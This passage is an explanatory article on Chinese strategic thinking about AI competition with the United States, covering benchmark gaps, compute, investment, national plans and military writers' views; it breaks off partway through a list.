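# Chinese strategic thinking on AI competition with the United States

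## Who speaks on AI strategy in China, and how the gap is measured

China and the United States build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat AI as a source of national power. American developers have led for years. Chinese officials, scholars, military writers and company scientists disagree about what China should aim for in response. Some would accept a gap small enough to be safe, others want to catch up or get ahead, and a few think the Americans are pursuing the wrong goal.

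Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running one takes compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The United States restricts China's access to the best of these.

Most Chinese positions come down to one of four aims:

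- *Not being left behind* is the minimum. China must avoid a gap so wide that the United States could coerce or surprise it. Second place is tolerable on this view, so long as it is a close second.
- *Catch-up* means closing the distance to the leader along the path the leader has taken, with the same kinds of model and the same kinds of chip.
- *Parity* means staying roughly level in the areas that matter most, without trying to defeat the rival.
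- *Leadership* means being ahead, whether in capability, in markets or in rule-making. A country can lead in one of these and trail in the others.

These goals can be stages of a single plan, since an official may want China to catch up this decade and lead in the next. They can also lead to different policies, because a country that only wants to avoid a dangerous gap can spend much less than one that wants to win.

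Other writers want to change what the contest is about. Two easily confused driving metaphors describe different strategies. Overtaking on the curve (弯道超车) means following the leader's technical track and passing at a moment of change, as a racing driver does in a bend. Changing lanes to overtake (换道超车) means developing a different technology. Some proposals set technical capability aside. China could put AI to work in more factories and hospitals than the United States does, supply other countries with cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, or try to write the international rules. Someone who judges China by one of these goals can concede that American models are better and still think China is doing well.

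### The speakers

Party and state documents carry the most authority. Ministries and provinces read national plans and Chinese leader Xi Jinping's speeches to learn what they should fund. These texts are good evidence of what the leadership has agreed to say in public, but they provide little evidence of its reasons because they omit the arguments that lost.

Individual officials also publish under their own names, and the office they hold affects how their writing should be read. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an article that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political and ideological security. He named two American model families, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, as examples of how AI makes software flaws easier to find and exploit. *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap* (2026), the Associated Press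 story on ABC News that reported his warning, also noted that top leaders want AI development to go faster. Because a security minister's job is to deal with threats, Chen's article probably reflects his ministry's concerns more than the country's overall aim.

State media repeat official positions and select good news. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an English-language article in the state newspaper China Daily, is typical. It quotes Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, who put China "two to three months" behind. Zhang is a serious scientist, but an editor chose that quotation for a readership that includes many foreigners.

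University scholars have more room to argue. Some of them advise officials, though readers can rarely tell from a published essay whether anyone in government asked for it or read it. For example, Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a detailed list of Chinese weaknesses in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), a long interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. She starts with advanced chips, including their manufacture, memory and supporting software, then lists inconsistent data standards, a shortage of specialist talent, and applications that work but are not yet reliable.

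Defence writers, many of them officers or researchers at military academies, write about "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), the Chinese military's term for war shaped by AI and autonomous systems. Their articles show which dangers people inside the armed forces are discussing, but not what the military has bought or would do in a crisis. Military authors everywhere also have reasons to stress a threat.

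Company scientists know the technology best but usually have something to sell. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, which presented his remarks in English. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as its American rival Nvidia. People at companies sometimes speak against their own interest, and those remarks deserve more weight. As Cai pointed out, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI conceded in the technical report for Kimi K3, a model it released in July 2026, that the model trails the strongest American systems. Earlier that year, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported a cautious mood in the industry, and Tang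 Jie, a founder of the model developer Z.ai, thought the gap might be widening. But pessimism can also help a firm that wants more chips or more state support.

### Limits of the evidence

Chinese leaders settle AI policy in private, and companies guard their technical position, though information occasionally leaks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript of remarks by Liang Wenfeng, founder of the model developer DeepSeek, and finds them strikingly specific about Huawei's hardware and DeepSeek's own computing resources. Public statements are seldom that detailed. Government discussions are probably also franker than the published record.

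Censorship narrows the record further. Authors and editors know roughly what they may print, so open disagreement tends to be about means, such as the choice of technology or market and the pace. The absence of published attacks on a policy therefore does not mean that people agree with it.

Audience matters as well. Cai gave her interview in Chinese, and the Fudan centre where she is deputy director translated it into English. She says in it that years of chip restrictions have failed to keep Chinese models away from the frontier. That may well be right, but it is also what a Chinese scholar would want people in Washington to hear. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, makes a broader version of this point in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that officials and AI firms, particularly in the United States and China, use talk of a race strategically to fend off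 regulation. If he is right, people who make claims about who is ahead may be doing so to argue for something else.

Translation can also mislead readers. The Chinese term 通用人工智能, "general AI", can mean human-level AI or merely general-purpose AI. A translator who always writes "AGI", the usual English abbreviation for human-level AI, can make a plan for versatile industrial software read like a plan for human-level AI. Chinese writers usually say "open source" where specialists would say "open-weight". Translators also choose what to translate, which probably favours striking texts over representative ones.

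### What "2.7% behind" means

All of these speakers make claims about the size of the gap, which depends heavily on how it is measured. The best-known figure comes from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, whose *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one as of March 2026. The Chinese business outlet Caixin Global reported this under the headline *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

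The 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464. This does not mean that the Chinese model got 2.7% fewer answers right.

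Only differences carry meaning on a scale like this. If one model is *d* points above another, it should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a 40-point difference, the stronger model wins about 56% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−0.1)) is about 0.56. The percentage gap between the scores, however, depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any votes.

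A 56–44 split is still close, but it measures what people preferred on the questions they happened to ask, and two good models both give good answers to easy questions. A high rating may also partly reflect adaptation to Arena. Stanford HAI cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers can privately test several variants of a model and that extra data from the platform helps a model do well on Arena-style tests.

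Tests with right and wrong answers give a different picture. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), ran DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models in April 2026. These are some of its results for DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
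| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Moving programs to another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both score near the ceiling on the mathematics tests, which leaves almost no room for a gap to show. CAISI combined nine tests into one rating for each model, 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every 200 points on its scale triples the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14. The same lead produces a small difference in success rates on an easy task and a much larger one on a hard task. If DeepSeek's model solves an easy task 97% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 99.8% chance, a difference of under three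 percentage points. On a hard task that DeepSeek's model solves 5% of the time, GPT-5.5 has a 43% chance.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Judging by the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag was about two months. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a reason for some caution, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. Some of its tests are also private, which makes them hard for developers to train for. For hard tasks, eight months seems the better guess.

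Kimi K3 is a similar case. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July 2026. That month, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI asked it to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser engine into working attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It never managed to run the attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, while the most cyber-capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The tests were preliminary and narrow, and Kimi K3 did complete the whole break-in in one of ten attempts. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed it down to ninth in the general ranking, according to ABC News.

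Estimates in months vary about as much as the percentages do. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* gives a British government estimate of four to seven months for open-weight models from any country. Zhang's estimate of two to three months is at the optimistic end. China Daily also reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3%, "the lowest on record", down from 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May. Yet Stanford's figure was 2.7% in March, and briefly 0.4% in February 2025. The two series cannot be measuring the same thing, so a headline writer can choose between them.

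The data also leave out models that labs keep internal, whichever test is used. People can vote only on models that a developer makes available, and CAISI's comparison over time covers only publicly released ones. American labs use stronger models internally that they have not released. Chinese labs presumably hold some back as well, but if the Americans hold back more, or for longer, the true gap is wider than any of these figures, by an amount outsiders cannot determine.

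### Money and machines

The gap in private AI investment is large, but its size depends on the period measured. Stanford HAI reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, a ratio of 23 to 1. This is partly because 2025 was an exceptional year, in which US investment grew by 160% and Chinese investment by 32%. Over the whole period from 2013 to 2025, the ratio is a little under 6 to 1.

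The figure also leaves out state money, which matters far more in China than in the United States. Government guidance funds, which are state-backed and have both commercial and policy goals, put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Cai makes the same objection and adds that the figure omits public spending on infrastructure. The objection is fair, but state money probably does not close the gap, since $184 billion spread evenly over 24 years is less than $8 billion a year. Spending was surely uneven, though, and nobody has a good total for 2025. The 23 to 1 ratio is best read as a comparison of private financing alone.

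Compute is harder to count because Chinese companies disclose little. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia to identify the cooling units on its buildings. They estimated how much heat those units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the site held. They estimated that it had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

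Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if their figure for Colossus is right. Horinger may not be China's biggest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another campus in Inner Mongolia, or about 11% of Colossus 2. Even so, the best Chinese candidates are several times smaller than the American leader. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

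China looks less far behind in national totals than in a comparison of single sites. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China against 56 in the United States, or somewhat more than 40%. They also found that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. The gigawatt totals include data centers of every kind, and Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's, so the ratio overstates China's position in AI. China is strongest in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe a vast expansion of power supply that could help narrow the gap.

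Which of these numbers matters depends on the aim. Someone who mainly fears coercion should look at the hardest cyber tasks and at compute, which offer China little reassurance. For parity through applications, more relevant evidence is that China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, or that a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a popular marketplace for AI models, in the autumn of 2026.

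### American restrictions in three stages

Much of the Chinese argument is a response to American policy. In her interview with Guancha.cn, Cai divides that policy into three stages, one for each administration.

During Donald Trump's first term, she says, Washington began to treat technology competition as a security matter, with AI as one strategic technology among several. It mostly acted against individual firms and deals, with Huawei the best-known case. Its tools were investment screening, export licences and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not sell certain goods without a licence.

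The Biden administration targeted the whole process by which China could build frontier AI. In 2022 it introduced export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, along with more equipment and software. Officials called this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few critical technologies. Cai complains that the list of protected technologies kept growing.

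Cai sees a shift in Trump's second term towards a contest over whose AI the rest of the world uses. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for exporting a complete American package of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies and partners. She also thinks policy has become more transactional and leaves more to executive discretion. After Kimi K3 appeared, American officials discussed restricting Chinese models themselves. She thinks they could do so without announcing a ban, by making the models legally and commercially risky for American firms to use.

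The division into stages simplifies the history. Cai herself writes that the first Trump administration was already extending its export controls to transactions outside the United States, which goes beyond acting firm by firm. She also stresses that all three administrations saw China as the main rival in AI and treated advanced chips as a security matter.

She thinks further restrictions could backfire by turning China's effort to catch up into a contest between open-model ecosystems, but her view is more cautious than a common Chinese claim that pressure only makes China stronger. She expects higher costs first, then a push to find domestic substitutes, and a real jump in capability only after a long time, if at all. She warns that the pressure could entrench the gap if Chinese firms respond with duplicate projects and poor substitutes.

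## The 2017 national plan: catch up, then lead by 2030

China had an official plan for catching up before most of these restrictions existed. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Under the plan, China would draw level with the leading countries and then pass them. The state research programme that followed, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目*, had a two-step strategy, 并跑、领跑 ("run alongside, run in front").

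### Reasons and starting point

The plan opens with the aim of building China's "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI, an odd phrase given that China admitted in the same document to being behind. The phrase probably refers to moving first in what the plan describes as a new stage of AI, driven by big data, supercomputing and brain science, among other things. A country can start early on a new stage without having led the previous one.

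The 2017 plan also cited security as a reason for planning AI at the national level. It said that the major developed countries already treated AI as a way to protect national security and were competing over core technology, talent and standards, while China's own security situation had become "more complex".

The plan also described AI as a "new engine of economic development". Chinese growth had slowed to what officials called the "new normal", and the population was ageing. Officials expected AI to raise productivity and improve schools, medical care and pensions. They also expected it to help the state keep order by promptly detecting "group cognition and psychological changes". International competition was only one of the plan's purposes, and much of the text concerns domestic problems.

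The State Council acknowledged that China lacked "major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and key equipment. Chinese research institutes and companies had little international influence, the country had far too few top specialists, and its infrastructure, regulations and standards needed work. But China ranked second in the world for scientific papers and patents, led in voice and image recognition, and had plenty of data and a huge market. Cai's 2026 inventory of weaknesses still includes advanced chips and a shortage of talent.

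### The three steps and what came of them

These are the plan's main goals for each date:

| Date | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
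| 2030 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

China probably missed its 2020 target for the size of its core AI industry. Wang Zhijun, a vice minister of industry, put that size at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). The industry would have had to almost triple in a year to meet the target.

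Research came closer to the goal. Tsinghua University's *人工智能发展报告 2020* (2020), a review of the previous decade, placed China just behind the United States in more than ten subfields, including machine learning, language processing and chip technology. China published more papers on multimedia and the Internet of Things, but still had to catch up in robotics, computing theory and three other fields. Measured by research output, China was roughly "in step". But its strong chip research did not enable it to make the best chips, so the American export controls of 2022 could hurt it.

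By 2025 the plan's targets for the size of the core AI industry looked far too low. The minister of industry, Li Lecheng, said in March 2026 that the industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025*, 2026). That is three times the plan's target for 2025 and more than its target for 2030.

The official figures are hard to reconcile, however. CAICT, a state-backed think tank, estimated in its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025) that the core industry grew 24% in 2024 to more than 900 billion yuan, which implies about 726 billion yuan in 2023. To reach that from Wang's 51 billion in 2019, the industry would have had to nearly double every year for four years and then slow abruptly. Some of that growth was real, but officials probably also began to count more companies as "core".

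Local figures add to the doubt. In *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025), the Beijing Municipal Government valued the capital's core AI industries at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and called this half the national total. By CAICT's estimate, it was less than 40%. A target in yuan is less precise than it looks when different offices define the industry differently.

The 2025 goal for technology, by contrast, was one China could hardly miss. A single success would satisfy "some technologies and applications", and the plan describes China as already leading the world in voice and image recognition in 2017. China did much better than the goal required. According to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), Chinese developers made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models in March 2026, second only to the United States.

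China did less well on a harder goal for the same year, "major breakthroughs in basic theories". In a speech in June 2024, Xi acknowledged shortcomings in China's "original innovation capabilities". Williams (2025) adds in *Winning the Defining Contest* that Xi has conceded that China did not make some major breakthroughs, including large language models. Xi may have been severe because he wanted more effort from his scientists, but he was also admitting that a long campaign under his own leadership had fallen short.

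The plan also promised the "initial establishment" of AI laws by 2025. China has rules for registering algorithms and assessing their security. It had no general AI law by the autumn of 2025, though the government had been working on one since mid-2023. Whether China missed the target depends on how "initial" is interpreted.

Several other goals have no test for whether they have been met, such as AI becoming "the main driving force" of industrial upgrading or Chinese industry entering the "first echelon". The plan also doesn't define "related industries", which could include almost any factory that buys software. The industry ministry's three-year plan had some concrete metrics, but they ran only to 2020. DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published a translation of that plan in January 2018 as *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*.

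The State Council did not specify how to measure the 2030 goal of becoming the "primary AI innovation center." A country could qualify by research papers, leading models, investment or the location of top scientists. China is far from first in private investment and compute, but it already has a good case for first place in the spread of open-weight models.

Vague goals are still useful in the Chinese system because they let ministries and provinces work out the details. Williams notes that local governments provided two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022, so a phrase in a State Council plan can influence a great deal of spending outside the State Council's own budget. The drawback is that the leadership can declare success after almost any outcome.

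### The April 2025 Politburo session

On April 25, 2025, the Politburo, the two dozen or so most senior figures in the Communist Party, held its second study session on AI. The first, in October 2018, emphasized steady growth under control, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). The fullest public account of the 2025 session is Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

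Xi told his colleagues to "face disparities head-on", meaning they should admit that China was still behind. He wanted China to master high-end chips and foundational software and to build an AI system that was "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), so that no foreign supplier could cripple it. He said China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority" in AI. He also wanted AI work to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and pointed to China's abundant data, industrial base and large market.

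DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* presents specialists' differing conclusions. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing believes it can win through adoption instead of racing to human-level AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society focused on the passage about chips, which he saw as a response to an existential threat, and wrote "game on for AI supremacy". The two conclusions are closer than they look, because China needs chips both to spread AI and to build better models.

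Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed that the summary doesn't mention large language models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or human-level AI. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured to the Politburo, specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition, not the kind of model behind the current boom. If the leadership had decided to race for human-level AI, this session was a strange way to prepare. Still, officials wrote the summary for publication, and they may have left out the parts of the discussion that would alarm Washington.

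### AI Plus

Four months later, in August 2025, the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a detailed policy that gave the push for applications its own targets. AI Plus (人工智能+), the programme to spread AI through industry, services and government, had started as a slogan in the government's 2024 work report, according to SCMP's *China is banking on AI as next driver of growth* (2025). The policy covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation.

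Its main targets concern use:

- By 2027, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70%.
- By 2030, it should exceed 90%, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

The percentages are hard to interpret because the policy does not specify what they measure. The 70% could refer to people, households, companies or devices sold. "Smart devices" include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. China could reach 70% with little change to how anyone works if owning one phone with a built-in assistant is enough to count, but the target is very ambitious if it means companies that have handed real tasks to agents.

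Besides adoption, the State Council wanted AI Plus to bring more basic theory, new model architectures, "multi-path" research (several technical approaches at once), better AI chips and very large computing clusters. It also wanted AI to speed up scientific discoveries "from zero to one", the Chinese shorthand for original breakthroughs. A follow-up policy for manufacturing, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. China still wanted to lead, but much of that ambition had shifted from AI technology in general to its use and to open models.

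### The 2026–2030 plan

The national legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026–2030 in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. In the same collection, Triolo called AI "the organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation.

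Other readers found the plan cautious. Caixin called its tone on AI "remarkably subdued", and the text partly supports this. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, has a table of twenty headline indicators, from life expectancy to grain capacity, and none of them measures AI. The closest is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which is meant to rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. The plan aims for "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" of science and technology, without committing China to lead in any particular one. On AI, it aims to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

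News coverage has made the plan sound more aggressive about AI than it is. *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI*, a March 2026 article posted by MIT FutureTech, links the plan's "extraordinary measures" to a bid for world leadership in AI and quantum technology. In EUCLERA's translation, the passage on "unconventional measures" concerns chips, machine tools, instruments, basic software, materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the next section, where the planners promise to "strengthen strategic technology deployment". Chips and software matter greatly for AI, but the emergency language is about dependence on foreigners, not about getting to human-level AI first.

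The same article quotes the scholar Meicen Sun, who said that five years earlier the mood among Chinese science policymakers was still that "we don't want to be too far behind the US". Yet the official goal of leading the world by 2030 was already four years old at that point. If she is right, many of the people carrying out the 2017 plan took it to mean something closer to not being left behind, and formal targets are a poor guide to what officials expect.

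The word "initiative" recurs in all these texts. The 2017 plan aimed for China to seize the "strategic initiative" in AI competition. In April 2025 Xi wanted to "firmly grasp the initiative" in AI development and governance. The 2026 plan sought to secure the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Having the initiative means being able to act on one's own timetable instead of reacting to someone else's. A country can have it while leading, at parity or even slightly behind, so officials with quite different aims can all support this goal.

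### Has Beijing swapped leadership for adoption?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI", or human-level AI. By their account, most influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see current models as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. The leadership has not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. The government wants AI to bring growth and help the economy move away from cheap exports. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly concludes that the 2026 plan favours broad use of AI over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

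CSET researchers accept that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but they think it is still pursuing leadership as well, and that it pursues both goals through large language models, systems modelled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely way to reach an early form of human-level AI. They see a factory robot as both an application and an experiment, so they do not think China has to choose between adoption and leadership.

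The evidence for state support is solid. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has existed since 2020 under Zhu Songchun, who favours a different technical route from large language models. In 2022 it began hosting a national key laboratory for general AI. An earlier CSET study collected 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors, from 2018 to 2022, on what its researchers judged to be precursors of human-level AI.

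That study is weaker evidence about priorities. The researchers picked the papers by hand and set aside thousands on routine applications, so the collection cannot show how much of China's AI effort goes to general AI. Their categories were also broad enough to include work on perception, robot navigation and recognizing emotions in faces. Only 61 of the papers dealt with general AI itself without tackling a specific problem. The study does establish that the interest is real and widespread, which was its aim.

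#### What "general AI" means in the plans

The 2026 planners wrote of "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Specialists disagree about whether the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, means human-level or general-purpose AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) treats the phrase as the first mention of human-level AI in a major national policy document. Johanna Costigan, a co-editor of the DigiChina collection, reads it as "general-purpose" AI and notes that the government's one-year work report omits it. She infers that officials consider general AI worth pursuing in the long term but not urgent.

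CSET, by contrast, traces the ambition back to the 2017 plan and describes general AI as a key to its first-mover advantage. That goes further than the plan's main goals, since none of the three dated steps mentions general AI. The closest is the 2030 aim of breakthroughs in "brain-inspired", autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence.

The context in the 2026 plan supports both meanings. The phrase comes at the end of a sentence about agents, embodied AI and models that handle images and sound as well as text, which fits the general-purpose meaning. But under brain science, the plan also calls for building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which seems an unlikely approach if the goal is only more versatile office software. The drafters may have liked a term that scientists and provincial officials could interpret differently. In either case, the plan uses the verb "explore",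 sets no date or numerical target, and names no responsible ministry.

#### Money and warnings about waste

Spending is better evidence than wording, but the published record does not separate spending on the two aims. Much of the visible support goes to Chinese hardware and to companies in general. In the DigiChina collection, Charles Sun of Yale describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and power subsidies that reportedly halve electricity costs for some data centers using Chinese AI chips. A subsidized data center can run hospital software or train a frontier model. Triolo adds that bank loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

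Some details suggest restraint. The 2026 plan provides only for "feasibility studies" of ultra-large computing clusters, which American developers are already building. But China cannot buy enough of the best chips to fill many such clusters, so its caution may reflect American export controls as much as its own priorities. If the chip shortage eased, it might become clear that China had emphasized adoption partly out of necessity.

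A government still committed to the AI race could also want to curb disorderly investment, although Beijing's warnings about it are sometimes taken as another sign that it is cooling on the race. Xi's theme in April 2025 was "orderly" development, AI Plus includes tighter risk management for state investments in AI, and the 2026 plan has a passage on the "orderly development of computing infrastructure". That passage is aimed at waste, and reducing waste would be just as useful to a government that wanted to concentrate its chips for frontier research. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that local governments had raced to build data centers to meet official targets, often with little regard for power supply or demand, and the central government now wants more say over where capacity goes. She says state-owned companies and government agencies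 also tended to run their own computers instead of renting cloud services. That left many small data centers competing for scarce AI chips and using them less efficiently than the big cloud companies could, so the plan also promotes public cloud services.

CSET's view that China is pursuing both AI adoption and human-level AI therefore fits the evidence better, provided that it doesn't imply equal priority. Adoption has deadlines, percentage targets and a place in every ministry's work, while human-level AI has only laboratories, permission and a line in the five-year plan. The 2026 planners also promised leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical routes, so the decision to pursue human-level AI rests partly with people like DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who has said publicly that he wants to build it. This doesn't rule out a secret programme or a private decision by Xi, but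 a large programme would need chips, power and staff on a scale that is difficult to hide, and nobody has yet produced good evidence of one.

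## Chinese defence writers and the fear of being left behind

China's civilian timetable calls for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese military authors are less sure they have that long, because a war could come first. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng (2025) studied 140 Chinese articles to find out how much of this worry concerns the United States.

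Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, and collected every article with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in its title. The 140 articles date from 1988 to 2022 and total more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Zeng reviewed them all, then used text-analysis software to count words and list those that most often appeared next to "USA". Their authors are mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, and most work at military institutes, universities or companies.

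The United States appears in 90 of the 140 articles (64%), and authors mention it more often than all other countries combined. These counts measure attention, not fear, because citing an American drone programme as a technical example counts the same as warning of an American attack.

Zeng based his broader conclusions on his reading of the texts. He found that Chinese authors admire American military AI, measure China's progress against it, and concentrate on catching up rather than overtaking. Nearly all of them want China to act urgently. The sample contains no secret documents, and it probably exaggerates the enthusiasm for military AI, since people who expect little from the technology have less reason to write about it.

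The dates also suggest American influence. In the earliest article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang discussed American software that helped commanders make decisions and thought China should "have some sense of urgency". Chinese defence authors then showed little interest until 2015. By then the Pentagon had announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve the American military advantage with AI and other new technology. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and the White House published a national plan for AI research. The most cited of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo works and what its methods could do for military command. But China's own AI plan followed in 2017 and may explain some of the later growth in articles.

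### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese doctrine describes military modernisation as three overlapping phases: mechanization (better machines), informatization (networks and data) and intelligentization (AI and related technologies). The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) suggests that the definitions are deliberately vague. Military authors therefore work out much of the idea in journals and the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily.

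Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, explains how most of these writers think AI would be used in war. A modern force consists of sensors, communication links, command posts and weapons, and it works only while information moves between them. The PLA wants to break those connections first and then, if necessary, destroy the isolated parts with long-range weapons. AI would help it find the critical points in a network too complex for human staff to analyse in time. It would also help Chinese forces adapt faster than the enemy.

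Some proposals are quite specific. In "swarm attrition warfare", large numbers of autonomous machines would overwhelm a defence. In "dormant assault warfare", machines would lie hidden near a target until someone activated them. But Dahm's main point is that Chinese writers see all this as an extension of plans the PLA had already made for fighting with networks and data, which they think AI makes workable.

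### The argument from vulnerability

Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, gave a compact version of the case for catching up in 2017. Wang wrote that the United States had released the Third Offset Strategy to widen its lead, and that "being backward means being under the control of others". China had to develop military AI urgently or face a "huge generation gap". The argument has three steps:

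1. AI changes how wars are fought. Software can sort sensor data, suggest targets and coordinate weapons faster than human staff can, so the side with better AI acts sooner.
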